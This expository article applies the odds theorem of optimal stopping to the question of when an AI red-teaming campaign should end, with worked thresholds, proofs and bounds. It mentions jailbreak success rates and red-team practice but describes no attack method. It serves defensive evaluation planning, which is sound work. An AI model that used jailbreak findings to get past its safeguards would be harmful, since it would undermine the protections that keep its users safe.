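# When to stop a red-teaming campaign: the odds theorem and the independence it assumes

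## The decision to stop, and the mathematical problem it resembles

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, usually before its release, to find its weaknesses before hostile users do. The odds theorem, published by the mathematician F. Thomas Bruss in 2000, gives the best rule for someone who watches a series of chance events, such as throws of a die, and wants to stop on the last success. A red team faces a decision that looks similar, because it has to choose when to stop without seeing what further rounds of attacks would bring. The theorem can guide that choice only to the extent that attacks on a model resemble throws of a die.

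### Campaigns, rounds and successes

Armies used red teams before AI developers did. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the US military formally used the name as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. The term has a looser meaning in AI. A 2023 US executive order defined it as organised testing that looks for the weak points of an AI system, often in cooperation with the developer. Feffer and colleagues call this definition strikingly vague because it leaves open who should do the testing and how they should organise it. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a more concrete description, in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then repeatedly prompt it with different strategies to make it do that.

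In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call a testing effort a "campaign" when it is limited to one model or system, or to one area of concern. They list four key steps: choosing the testers, choosing the version of the model they will attack, giving them interfaces and instructions, and turning the results into evaluations. Deciding when to end the campaign is not one of the four. In the mathematical problem, a campaign is a planned series of attack rounds against one AI system, and the team sets the last round in advance.

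A round is any set of attacks that the team scores as one unit, such as a single attempt, a day of attacks or a week of them. It is a success if it produces at least one finding of the kind the team is looking for, usually a new jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

The chance of success in a round depends heavily on what counts as a round. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company's public record of its tests on AI models, reports the chance of a break per attempt. For attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Success against Astra is therefore rare if a round is one attempt, but if a round is a day of a hundred independent attempts, about 76% of rounds would include at least one break (1 − 0.986^100).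 Not every break is a new jailbreak, though, because one weakness can produce many breaks.

So the team needs to define "new" before the campaign starts. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. If scoring is generous about what counts as new, such a team succeeds every day. A stricter scorer would count only the first finding that exploits each underlying weakness.

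### Why ending a campaign is a decision

A red team always has more to try, so a campaign often ends when the time or budget runs out. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations at Microsoft, the last being that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes outside testers who used to get weeks with a model before its release and now get days. Researchers often share a single access point with other testers and soon hit its usage cap. Ahmad and colleagues add that red teaming by outside experts takes so much time and money that smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale.

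The yield of a red-teaming campaign tends to fall over time, because a team that takes the easy weaknesses first has only the hard ones left. Ahmad and colleagues also expect that jailbreaks may take more effort as models become more robust. That effort already varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, put the cost of reliably jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Another day of attacks on Grok 4.5 would probably find something, but a team attacking Fable 5 could work for a long time without knowing whether it has already made its last discovery.

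Software testers face the same difficulty in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* estimates the risk that remains when a campaign has found nothing. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of more fuzzing with the cost of a bug that outsiders learn about. Neither approach tries to identify the last discovery.

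A team would want to do that only in a special situation. Suppose a developer can do only one retraining run before release, and the run teaches the model to resist only the jailbreaks found by the time it starts. The developer wants the run to cover every jailbreak the campaign would find and to start as early as possible, so the best time to start is the moment of the last discovery. Say the campaign has 30 daily rounds and, if it ran its full course, would turn up new jailbreaks on days 2, 3, 7, 12 and 21. The developer should start the run on day 21, because starting on day 12 would miss the last jailbreak and waiting until day 30 would waste nine days.

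On day 21, however, the team does not know that the next nine days would be empty, and by day 30, when it does know, it can no longer stop on day 21. It still has the jailbreaks on file, but it cannot recover the start date. If it does end the campaign on day 21, it never learns whether it chose well, because it does not run the rounds that would have shown this.

### Bruss's die

*Sum the Odds to One and Stop* (Bruss, 2000) begins with a game that has the same structure. Someone throws a fair die a fixed number of times, say 30, and a player tries to announce the last six at the moment it appears. The player gets only one announcement and must usually make it while throws remain, without knowing whether another six will follow.

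The natural plan is to let the early throws go by and then announce the first six among the last *m* throws. This wins if those *m* throws contain exactly one six. If they contain two or more, the player speaks too soon, and if they contain none there is nothing to announce. The single six can fall in any of *m* places. For each place, the chance of a six there is 1/6, and the chance that the other *m* − 1 throws all miss is 5/6 multiplied by itself *m* − 1 times. Adding up the *m* places gives

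chance of winning = *m* × (1/6) × (5/6)^(*m* − 1).

| Throws in the window (*m*) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 27.8% |
| 3 | 34.7% |
| 4 | 38.6% |
| 5 | 40.2% |
| 6 | 40.2% |
| 7 | 39.1% |
| 8 | 37.2% |
| 12 | 26.9% |
| 20 | 10.4% |

The values for five and six are both exactly 3125/7776. Lengthening the window from *m* throws to *m* + 1 multiplies the chance of winning by (*m* + 1)/*m* × 5/6. This factor is above 1 when *m* is less than 5, exactly 1 when *m* is 5, and below 1 when *m* is greater than 5. So the player should wait for either the last five or the last six throws.

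The tie occurs when a six comes up with five throws left. A player who announces it wins if none of the five is a six, which has probability (5/6)^5, or 40.2%. A player who lets it pass and announces the next six wins if exactly one of the five is a six, which has probability 5 × (1/6) × (5/6)^4, exactly the same. The player does better to let a six pass when more than five throws are left and to announce it when fewer than five are left.

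The two plans differ in how often they fail in each way. A player who waits for the last six throws announces a six too soon in 26.3% of games and has no six to announce in 33.5%. For a player who waits for the last five, those figures are 19.6% and 40.2%. For the developer, announcing too soon means a retraining run that misses a jailbreak, and having nothing to announce means reaching the end of the campaign without starting the run. Both failures count equally in the game, but a developer may well consider one worse and so have a reason to prefer one window to the other.

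Even the best plan loses the dice game about six times in ten, and similar loss rates are common in other problems of this kind. Bruss proved that when the odds of all rounds add up to at least one, the best rule wins more than 1/e of the time, or about 37%, but in many cases it does not win much more often than that.

### The last-success problem

The probability of an event is the fraction of times it would happen in a long run of repetitions, such as 1/6 for rolling a six. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of a six are (1/6)/(5/6), or 1/5. An event with probability 0.5 has odds of 1, and one with probability 0.9 has odds of 9. For rare events, the odds nearly equal the probability. For example, a probability of 0.014 gives odds of 0.0142.

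Rounds are independent if the results of some of them do not change the probabilities of the others. The chance that several things all happen is then the product of their separate chances, which justifies multiplying 5/6 by itself above. Independent rounds can have different probabilities. Bruss's theorem also covers games with biased dice, or with a different number of dice on each throw.

A stopping rule is a rule for deciding after each round whether to stop, using only what the player has seen so far. "Stop on the first success after day 20" is a stopping rule, but "stop on day 21 if nothing more is coming" is not, because it depends on future rounds.

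Bruss states the problem for *n* rounds. Let I_k be 1 if round *k* is a success and 0 if it is a failure. The player sees I_1 to I_n one at a time, may stop at any of them, and cannot return to an earlier one. Stopping at round *t* wins if I_t = 1 and every later indicator, from I_(t+1) to I_n, is 0. The task is to find the stopping rule that maximizes the probability of winning. Yoshinaga and Kawase (2023), in *The Last Success Problem with Samples*, illustrate it with a driver on the way to a movie theatre who wants the free parking space nearest the door and cannot turn back. They also point out that every rule loses if there are no successes.

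The odds theorem gives the best rule for this problem. As with the die, the rule is to let every round before a threshold round pass, then stop on the first success in that round or later. The odds of success in the individual rounds determine the threshold.

The odds theorem has many applications. Dendievel (2012), in *New Developments of the Odds Theorem*, applies it to the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates in random order and must hire or reject each on the spot. If a success is defined as a candidate better than all earlier ones, the last success is the best candidate. Yoshinaga and Kawase mention parking, maintenance planning for production equipment, and ethical choices in clinical trials. No published work appears to apply the theorem to red teaming. The closest work in security is *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), in which a defender chooses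 when to act against an intruder. That defender may stop several times and tries to maximize total reward, and the paper does not use the odds theorem.

A red team that wanted to use the theorem would have to satisfy four conditions, and each raises a question about real campaigns.

1. There is a fixed last round, and the team knows which it is. Do campaigns have one? In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, crowds of testers worked to time limits, while experts had more open-ended assignments.

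2. The team knows the probability of success in every round beforehand. Symmetry supplies the 1/6 for a fair die, but nothing comparable exists for a new model. Paindaveine (2026), in *Stopping on the last success with unknown odds*, observes that in most applications the probabilities are simply not available. Can a red team estimate them well enough?

3. The rounds are independent. Bruss remarks that where independence fails, counterexamples are easy to find. A jailbreak on Monday may well give the team ideas for Tuesday, or it may use up the weakness that Tuesday's attacks would have found. How strong are such effects, and what do they do to the rule?

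4. The payoff is all or nothing. It need not be, even for parking: in the original version of that problem, as Paindaveine describes it, the driver minimises the expected distance to the destination, so that a space one short of the best is nearly as good. In the last-success problem it is worth nothing. Should a retraining run that covers nine jailbreaks out of ten really score the same as no run at all?

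## Computing the threshold by adding odds backwards

A red team whose campaign meets these four conditions can find its threshold by converting each round's probability of success into odds, then adding the odds backwards from the last round until the total is one or more. The round where the sum ends is the threshold, and the team stops at the first success in that round or later.

### The algorithm in a ten-round campaign

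Let p_k be the probability of success in round *k*, q_k = 1 − p_k the probability of failure, and r_k = p_k/q_k the odds. For a campaign of *n* rounds, Bruss keeps two running results while working back from round *n*:

R_k = r_n + r_(n−1) + … + r_k

Q_k = q_n × q_(n−1) × … × q_k

R_k is the sum of the odds from round *k* to the end, and Q_k is the probability that none of those rounds succeeds. The threshold *s* is the latest round *k* for which R_k is at least one. The probability of winning is V = Q_s × R_s.

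Suppose a team plans ten weekly rounds against one model. It tries its most promising ideas first, so the probability of a new jailbreak falls from 0.80 in the first week to 0.10 in the tenth. The planned order causes this decline regardless of what the early rounds find, so the rounds can still be independent.

| Round | Probability of success | Odds | Sum of odds from here on (R) | Probability of no success from here on (Q) | Probability of winning with this threshold (Q × R) |
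|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.9000 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.288 | 0.7650 | 0.220 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.538 | 0.6120 | 0.329 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.871 | 0.4590 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.429 | 1.299 | 0.3213 | 0.418 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.667 | 1.966 | 0.1928 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 2.966 | 0.0964 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.500 | 4.466 | 0.0386 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.333 | 6.799 | 0.0116 | 0.079 |
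| 1 | 0.80 | 4.000 | 10.799 | 0.0023 | 0.025 |

The sum is 0.871 at round 7 and 1.299 at round 6, so the threshold is round 6. The team does not stop for anything it finds in the first five weeks, then ends the campaign at the first new jailbreak from week 6 on. It wins with probability 0.3213 × 1.299, or 0.418. A threshold of 7 would win with probability 0.400 and a threshold of 5 with probability 0.379. A team that stopped at the first success of the campaign would win 2.5% of the time.

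With the threshold at round 6, the team stops too soon in 26.1% of campaigns and reaches the end without a success to stop on in 32.1%. Moving the threshold by one round lowers the chance of winning by at most four percentage points, but moving it by three rounds in either direction cuts that chance by about half or more.

The calculation can stop at round 6 because the sum has reached one by then. The probabilities for rounds 1 to 5 don't affect the threshold or V, so the team needs good estimates only from round 6 onward. Errors in those estimates can still put the threshold at the wrong round.

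Adding the probabilities instead of the odds would give the same threshold in this campaign, because the probabilities sum to exactly 1.00 at round 6. The two methods give different thresholds when successes are more likely. If every round succeeds with probability 0.4, the odds are 0.667 per round, and their sum passes one after two rounds, counting back from the end, while the sum of the probabilities passes one after three. Waiting for the last two rounds wins with probability 0.48, compared with 0.432 for the last three. Bruss notes that the gap between the two thresholds can be arbitrarily large.

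The rounds can also differ in size. In one of Bruss's examples, a casino rolls one die in the last throw of a game, two in the throw before, three in the one before that, and so on. The player wants to announce the last throw that contains a six. Going backwards, the odds of a throw containing a six are 1/5, 11/25 and 91/125, with running totals of 0.2, 0.64 and 1.368. The player should therefore announce the first six in the last three throws, which wins 45.8% of the time however many throws come before those three. A red team that makes fewer attempts each day as a campaign winds down can do the same kind of calculation, provided that its attempts are independent.

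### Why no other rule does better

The proof begins with the simplest rules, which fix a threshold *k* in advance and stop at the first success from round *k* on. As with the die, such a rule wins when exactly one round from *k* to *n* succeeds.

Take one of these rounds, *j*. The probability that it succeeds while all the others from *k* on fail is p_j multiplied by the failure probabilities of the others. Since p_j equals r_j × q_j, this product is r_j × Q_k. Adding up the possible places for the single success gives

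probability of exactly one success from round *k* on = Q_k × R_k.

The proof first uses independence here, where it multiplies the probabilities of separate rounds. Without independence, the formula can fail badly. Suppose the last two rounds each succeed with probability 0.5 but always have the same result. The formula gives a probability of 0.5 for exactly one success, but the true probability is zero.

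The next step is to find the best *k*. Compare a threshold at round *k* with one at round *k* + 1. The two rules behave differently only if round *k* succeeds, which has probability p_k. The team with the earlier threshold then stops, and wins if no further success follows, with probability Q_(k+1). The team with the later threshold goes on, and wins if exactly one more follows, with probability Q_(k+1) × R_(k+1). Moving the threshold back from *k* + 1 to *k* therefore changes the probability of winning by

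p_k × Q_(k+1) × (1 − R_(k+1)).

Moving the threshold one round earlier raises the probability of winning while the odds of the later rounds add up to less than one, and lowers it once they add up to more. In the ten-round campaign, moving the threshold from 7 to 6 adds 0.30 × 0.459 × 0.129, or about 0.018. Moving it from 6 to 5 changes the probability by 0.40 × 0.3213 × (−0.299), or about −0.038. The sum of odds can only grow as earlier rounds are added, so once an earlier threshold does worse, all thresholds before it do worse still. As *k* grows from 1 to *n*, the probability of winning therefore rises to a single peak and then falls, apart from a possible tie at the top. In some campaigns the peak is at the first or the last round.

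This comparison also explains why the target is one. R_(k+1) is the probability of exactly one more success divided by the probability of none, so when it equals one, continuing for a single further success is as good a bet as stopping now. Ferguson (2016), in *The Sum-the-Odds Theorem with Application to a Stopping Game of Sakaguchi*, gives the rule as stopping at a success when the odds of future successes sum to less than one.

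This assumes that the team fixes its threshold before the campaign. A team might hope to do better by adjusting the threshold as results come in. After five successes in five weeks it may expect more, and after five failures it may want to stop at the first success it gets.

If the rounds are independent, neither reaction helps. The results of the first *k* rounds don't change the probability of no further success, which is Q_(k+1), or the probability of exactly one more. This is the second place where the proof uses independence. Bruss argues that a team that chooses its threshold as it goes along still gets one of the winning probabilities it could have calculated beforehand, and none of these exceeds the value at *s*.

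A rule could also switch back and forth, for instance by accepting a success in round 6, refusing one in round 7 and accepting one again in round 8. A backward argument covers every such rule at once. *A New Proof and Extension of the Odds-Theorem* (Grau Ribas, 2018) builds this argument by comparing stopping at a success with waiting for the next one.

1. A success in the last round is worth taking, since nothing can follow it.
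2. Suppose that in every round after *k* the best choice is to take a success. Then a team that refuses a success in round *k* will stop at the next one, and wins with probability Q_(k+1) × R_(k+1). A team that stops in round *k* wins with probability Q_(k+1). From the threshold on, R_(k+1) is below one, so stopping is better. The argument moves back one round at a time until it reaches *s*.
3. Before the threshold, R_(k+1) is at least one. Waiting for the next success is then at least as good as stopping, and the best way of going on cannot be worse than that.

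Stopping on a failure never wins, so the three steps cover every possible rule. Ano (2026), in *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems*, treats the theorem as an example of a wider class of "monotone" problems. In these, once stopping is better than waiting for one more opportunity, it stays better until the end, so a player who looks only one step ahead plays optimally.

If the ten-round team succeeds in week 6, stopping wins with probability 0.459, while waiting for the next success wins with probability 0.400. After a success in week 5, stopping wins with probability 0.321 and continuing with probability 0.418. These probabilities are the same whether all of the team's earlier rounds succeeded or none did.

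Most testers would find that hard to accept, often rightly, because the argument assumes the team already knows the probabilities. Paindaveine points out that a team that doesn't know them must estimate them from the same rounds in which it is trying to stop. A run of early successes is then a reason to expect more later. *New developments of the odds theorem* names independence as the main reason the best rule depends on a fixed round number. When each round's probability depends on the previous result, the best rule may accept successes in two separate stretches of the campaign and refuse them in between.

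### Ties, certain successes and low odds

Two thresholds tie for best when the sum of odds is exactly one. The term 1 − R_(k+1) in the comparison is then zero, so moving the threshold one round earlier makes no difference. The dice game has a tie because the odds of its last five throws add up to exactly one. Bruss proves that the best thresholds can tie only when the sum is exactly one, and that the two are then adjacent. His version of the rule selects the later round and Ano's selects the earlier one.

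A round that is certain to succeed has infinite odds, since its probability of failure is zero. Suppose that in the ten-round campaign the team knows week 7 will bring a new jailbreak. The odds of weeks 8 to 10 add up to only 0.538, so the sum passes one at week 7, which becomes the threshold. Stopping earlier would lose, because another success is sure to come. The formula Q × R now multiplies zero by infinity, so the chance of winning has to be worked out directly. The team stops in week 7 and wins if weeks 8 to 10 all fail, which has probability 0.612. Bruss (2019), in *Odds-Theorem and Monotonicity*, gives the general result that when the threshold round is certain to succeed, V is the product of the failure probabilities after it. A certain success in week 5 instead would make no difference, since the sum already reaches one at week 6.

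In a campaign against a very resistant model, the odds may add up to less than one. The threshold is then round 1, and the team should stop at its first success. With ten rounds at a probability of 0.05 each, the odds add up to 0.526 and the team wins with probability 0.315. It finds nothing in 59.9% of campaigns and stops too soon in only 8.6%. The rule is still the best one available, but the 1/e guarantee does not apply. *Bounds for the Success Probability in the Odds Theorem* (Kabaeva and Logachov, 2025) gives further bounds on V that depend on the number of rounds and the position of the threshold.

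### Adding rounds to the plan

Lengthening a campaign can lower the team's chance of winning. Suppose the team adds an eleventh week with a success probability of 0.08. The threshold stays at week 6, but V falls from 0.418 to 0.410. Bruss's 2019 paper proves that if the probabilities never increase from one round to the next, then once the total odds have reached one, adding another round cannot raise the probability of winning.

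Adding a round can raise the chance of winning if the new round is more likely to succeed than the earlier ones. The same paper compares a four-round game, with success probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.24 and 0.25, to one that adds a fifth round at 0.251. The best rule wins the four-round game with probability 0.4146 and the five-round game with probability 0.4215, even though the longer game has more rounds in which the last success could fall.

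The effect is much larger if a specialist joins the ten-round team for an eleventh week with a success probability of 0.6. The odds of that week alone are 1.5, so the threshold moves to week 11 and V rises to 0.6. The team now has the best chance of stopping on the last success if it ignores the first ten weeks of results and stops only if the specialist succeeds. That strategy doesn't suit a developer who needs to start retraining early. V measures how predictable the last success is, so a campaign with a low V may still find more jailbreaks than one with a high V.

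### Findings that can arrive at any moment

Scoring by the week is a convenience, since testers can find a jailbreak at any hour. The usual model for such events is a Poisson process. It assumes that findings arrive one at a time, at a rate that may change on a known schedule, and that the numbers of findings in non-overlapping periods are independent.

To apply the odds theorem, cut the campaign into slices so short that each is very unlikely to contain a finding. Odds and probability are then practically equal, so adding up the odds of the remaining slices gives the expected number of findings still to come. The rule becomes: stop at the first finding that arrives once the expected number still to come is at most one. If λ(*u*) is the rate of findings at time *u* and the campaign ends at time *T*, the threshold is the time τ at which

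∫ λ(*u*) d*u*, taken from τ to *T*, equals 1.

Bruss derives this version using the rate at which trials occur times the probability that a trial at that moment succeeds. For a red team, these would be the number of attempts per day and the success rate per attempt. A team that doubles its attempts per day while its success rate halves keeps the same threshold.

At a steady rate of one finding every five days, the team should stop at the first finding in the last five days, whether the campaign lasts 30 days or 300. A falling rate makes the threshold earlier. Suppose a 30-day campaign starts at two findings a day and the rate decays as 2 × e^(−*t*/10), where *t* is the number of days so far. The team can expect about 19 findings in all. The expected number still to come drops to one shortly after the end of day 23, so the team should stop at the first finding after that.

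The probability of exactly one finding in a stretch where *m* are expected is *m* × e^(−*m*). When *m* is one, this is 1/e, so a team using the best rule wins 36.8% of the time in every Poisson campaign with at least one expected finding. If fewer than one finding is expected in the whole campaign, the team should stop at the first finding. With half a finding expected, the team wins 30.3% of the time.

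The team is more likely to win if it scores by the day. If findings still arrive at a steady rate of one every five days, but each day counts as one round, a day has at least one finding with probability 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.181, which gives odds of 0.221. The odds for five days add up to 1.107, and V is 0.407 instead of 0.368. The gain comes from days with two or more findings, which count as a single success, so the team no longer loses by stopping at the first of them. Ano proves that whenever a team groups Poisson arrivals into rounds, the best rule for the rounds wins at least as often as the best rule for the individual arrivals.

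The same paper covers players who may stop more than once and win if any stop falls on the last success, such as a developer with money for two retraining runs. In the Poisson version, the developer should start the first run at the first finding that comes when at most 1.5 more are expected, and the second at the next finding that comes when at most one more is expected. If the campaign is long enough for both thresholds to matter, the developer wins with probability 1/e + 1/e^1.5, or 59.1%. For the ten-round campaign, Ano's formula puts the first threshold at week 5 and leaves the second at week 6. The second run raises the probability of winning from 41.8% to 67.0%.

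Jailbreaks may not arrive like a Poisson process. Bruss warns that if the total number of arrivals follows a given probability distribution, the number so far generally changes what to expect from the rest of the period. A model with a fixed number of weaknesses can behave this way, since each one the team finds leaves one fewer to find.

### The secretary problem as a special case

In the secretary problem, *n* candidates arrive in random order, and a success is a candidate better than all earlier ones. Candidate *k* is a success with probability 1/*k*, because each of the first *k* candidates is equally likely to be the best of them. These events are independent, because the order in which the first nine candidates arrived doesn't affect whether the tenth is better than all of them.

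The odds for candidate *k* are therefore 1/(*k* − 1). With ten candidates, the backward sum 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 is 0.996, just under one, and adding 1/3 at candidate 4 brings it to 1.329. The employer should pass over the first three candidates and then hire the first who is better than everyone before. The failure probabilities from candidate 4 on are 3/4, 4/5, ..., 9/10, and their product is 3/10. Hence V = 0.3 × 1.329, or 0.399.

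For large *n*, the sum from candidate *s* to the end is close to the natural logarithm of *n*/*s*. It reaches one when *s* is about *n*/e, and V approaches 1/e. This is the well-known advice to let the first 37% of candidates pass. *Introduction to Probability* (Jamnik and Sauerwald, 2025) gives an example with 50 candidates, in which the employer should let about the first 18 pass. Bruss published this solution of the secretary problem in 1984 but, by his own account, did not yet see the general theorem behind it.

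The first candidate is always the best so far, so round 1 is a certain success. This causes no trouble with three or more candidates, because the backward sum reaches one before round 1. The sum also never equals one exactly, so there are no ties. Bruss's 2019 paper proves that there are no ties and shows that V falls strictly with every candidate added after the third.

The employer can also see candidates in daily groups and choose the best of each day's group before moving on. The probability that a group contains the best candidate so far is its size divided by the number seen so far, including that group. In the 2019 paper's example, the employer sees 15 candidates over five days, with three on each of the first two days and groups of two, three and four on the remaining days in any order. Seeing the larger groups first gives the highest chance of hiring the best candidate, 44.8%. The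 chance is 42.9% with the smallest group first and the largest last.

A red team that wanted to stop on the most severe finding of a campaign would face the secretary problem. It would have to know the number of findings in advance, and the findings would have to arrive in random order of severity. The random order determines the probabilities, so the team would not have to estimate them. Testers who improve with practice would violate the random-order condition, because their later findings would tend to be more severe.

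## What the 1/e guarantee covers, and which decisions it fits

The best rule wins 41.8% of the time in the ten-round campaign, 40.2% in the dice game and 39.9% in the secretary problem with ten candidates. All three figures are a little above 1/e, or 36.8%. None could be below it, because the best rule wins with probability above 1/e whenever the odds of all rounds add up to at least one, whatever the individual probabilities are. This figure matters to a red team only if a win in the mathematical problem is what the team wants.

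### Two proofs of the lower bound

The chance of winning is V = Q_s × R_s. Write R for R_s, the sum of the odds from the threshold on, and *m* for the number of rounds in that stretch. A round with odds *r* fails with probability 1/(1 + *r*), so

V = R / [(1 + r_s) × … × (1 + r_n)].

In his 2000 paper, Bruss asked how large the product in the denominator can be when the odds have a fixed total. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are all equal, so this one is at most (1 + R/*m*)^*m*. That expression rises towards e^R as *m* grows but never reaches it. Therefore

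V > R × e^(−R).

The lower bound R × e^(−R) equals 1/e when R is exactly one. R is usually larger, because the odds of the threshold round bring the sum above one, and the bound falls as R grows. In the ten-round campaign, R is 1.299 and the lower bound is only 0.354. The bound is much weaker when the last round has a success probability of 0.8. The odds of that round are 4, so the lower bound is 0.073, although a team that waits for the last round wins with probability 0.8.

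Bruss (2003) closed this gap in *A Note on Bounds for the Odds Theorem of Optimal Stopping* by treating the threshold round separately. Let *y* be the odds of the threshold round and *x* the sum of the odds of all later rounds. By the definition of the threshold, *x* is less than one and *x* + *y* is at least one.

1. Apply the earlier inequality to the later rounds only. Their part of the product is at most e^*x*, so V ≥ (*x* + *y*) / [(1 + *y*) × e^*x*].
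2. Because *x* is below one, this fraction grows with *y*. It is smallest when *y* is as small as the threshold allows, which is 1 − *x*. Hence V ≥ 1 / [(2 − *x*) × e^*x*].
3. The natural logarithm of (2 − *x*) × e^*x* is *x* + ln(1 + (1 − *x*)). Since ln(1 + *u*) is less than *u* for every positive *u*, the total is less than *x* + (1 − *x*), or one. The denominator is therefore below e, and V is above 1/e.

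For the ten-round campaign, with *x* = 0.871 and *y* = 0.429, the first step gives a lower bound of 0.381 and the second gives 0.371. Both are below the true value of 0.418 but above 1/e.

These formulas do not apply directly if the threshold round is certain to succeed. In that case, V is the product of the later failure probabilities. Grau Ribas (2018), in *A Note on Last-Success Problems*, shows that this product is greater than e^(−*x*), and so again greater than 1/e.

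### Sharper bounds for particular campaigns

No guarantee higher than 1/e holds for every campaign whose odds add up to at least one. Allaart and Islas (2016), in *A sharp lower bound for choosing the maximum of an independent sequence*, found the worst case for each number of rounds. If such a campaign has *n* rounds, the best rule wins with probability at least (1 − 1/(*n* + 1))^*n*, and exactly that when every round has success probability 1/(*n* + 1). With five rounds, that success probability is 1/6, the same as rolling a six with a fair die, and the chance of winning is 40.2%. It is 38.6% with ten rounds and just under 37.0% with a hundred, and it keeps falling towards 1/e. Yoshinaga and Kawase state that the 1/e limit applies to all stopping rules, including randomised ones.

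A team that knows more about its campaign can get a better guarantee. Grau Ribas shows that if the smallest success probability from the threshold on is 1/*k* for a whole number *k*, the best rule wins with probability at least (1 − 1/*k*)^(*k* − 1). In 2025, Kabaeva, Logachov and Yambartsev derived bounds on V that use R and *m*, the number of rounds from the threshold on. If R is at most 1 + 1/(*m* − 1), V is at least (1 + 1/*m*)^(−*m*). If R is larger, as it is in the ten-round campaign, V is above (1 + 1/(*m* − 1))^(−(*m* − 1)).

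| Source of the bound | What the team must know | Guarantee for the ten-round campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Bruss, 2000 | Sum of odds at the threshold | 0.354 |
| Bruss, 2003 | That all odds add up to at least one | 0.368 |
| Allaart and Islas | The same, and the number of rounds | 0.386 |
| Grau Ribas | The same, and the smallest probability from the threshold on | 0.387 |
| Kabaeva and colleagues | Sum of odds and number of rounds from the threshold on | 0.410 |
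| Exact calculation | Every probability from the threshold on | 0.418 |

Kabaeva and colleagues also prove an upper bound, R/(1 + R), which is 0.565 here. A campaign reaches it only if all the odds from the threshold on belong to a single round, in which case the team knows exactly where the last success would fall.

A team that knows every probability can calculate V and doesn't need a bound. The bounds help earlier, when the plan is still rough. For example, a team that knows only that its threshold leaves five rounds can count on at least a 40.2% chance of winning. But these guarantees apply only to the best rule, and a team with the wrong threshold can fall below them. In the ten-round campaign, a threshold at week 4 wins only 28.6% of the time. If the rounds are dependent, even the best rule's chance of winning can fall below 1/e.

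### When the odds add up to less than one

Suppose a team plans five rounds against a very resistant model, each with a 5% chance of success. The odds are 0.0526 per round and add up to only 0.263. The best rule is to stop at the first success, and it wins with probability 0.774 × 0.263, or 0.204.

In this campaign, the team makes the mistake of stopping too soon only 2.3% of the time. Almost all the losses come from the 77.4% of campaigns that find nothing, which no stopping rule can win. Yoshinaga and Kawase show that the chance of finding nothing always lies between e^(−R) and 1/(1 + R), where R is now the sum of the odds of all rounds. With R at 0.263, the range is 76.9% to 79.2%, so no rule could win more than 23.1% of campaigns with this sum, however the odds were spread over the rounds.

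Grau Ribas analyses two changes to the game that deal with empty campaigns. In one, the player repeats the whole game until at least one success appears. The best rule stays the same, but its chance of winning in the five-round campaign rises from 20.4% to 90.0%. Whenever the odds add up to one or less, the rule's chance of winning this version is at least 1/(e − 1), or 58.2%.

The other change lets the player predict at the start that no success will come. The player should do so when the odds add up to less than one. In the five-round campaign, this prediction is right 77.4% of the time. With this option, the chance of winning is above 1/e however low the odds are. For a developer with one retraining run, the prediction would mean starting the run before the campaign, expecting the testers to have nothing to add.

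### What the rule counts as a loss

In Bruss's 2003 paper, finding nothing and stopping too early are both defined as losses. The ten-round campaign has the following outcomes when the team uses the best threshold, week 6.

| Outcome | Share of campaigns | Successful weeks missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team stops on the last success | 41.8% | None | Win |
| No success comes from week 6 on, and the campaign runs to its end | 32.1% | None | Loss |
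| The team stops with one success still to come | 20.7% | One | Loss |
| The team stops with two or more still to come | 5.4% | Two or more | Loss |

Most red teams would object to the second row. They keep a record of everything they find, so a campaign that runs all ten weeks misses none of the jailbreaks it could have found. The only drawback is the time spent on the last few weeks. If the aim is to miss nothing, the rule succeeds in 73.9% of campaigns, while running all ten weeks always succeeds.

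The rule can still be worth using if it saves enough time. On average it ends the ten-round campaign 2.0 weeks early and misses 0.32 successful weeks, so it saves about six weeks of testing for each successful week it misses. A team that would rather do six more weeks of testing than miss one jailbreak is better off finishing the campaign. Many teams would make that choice, because hostile users may find the missed jailbreak after release.

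An extension of the odds theorem can address part of this objection. Ferguson considered a player who receives 1 for a win, ω for never stopping, and nothing for stopping too soon. *New developments of the odds theorem* gives the result. If the rounds are independent, only the target changes, and the player should stop at a success once the odds of the future rounds add up to at most 1 − ω. This is because a player who lets a success pass can still win if exactly one more success comes, and receives ω if none does.

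In the ten-round campaign, the threshold moves later as the value of a full run increases.

| Value of a full run (ω) | Threshold | Stops on the last success | Stops too soon | Runs to the end without stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Week 6 | 41.8% | 26.1% | 32.1% |
| 0.13 to 0.46 | Week 7 | 40.0% | 14.1% | 45.9% |
| 0.46 to 0.71 | Week 8 | 32.9% | 5.9% | 61.2% |
| 0.71 to 0.89 | Week 9 | 22.0% | 1.5% | 76.5% |
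| Above 0.89 | Week 10 | 10.0% | 0% | 90.0% |

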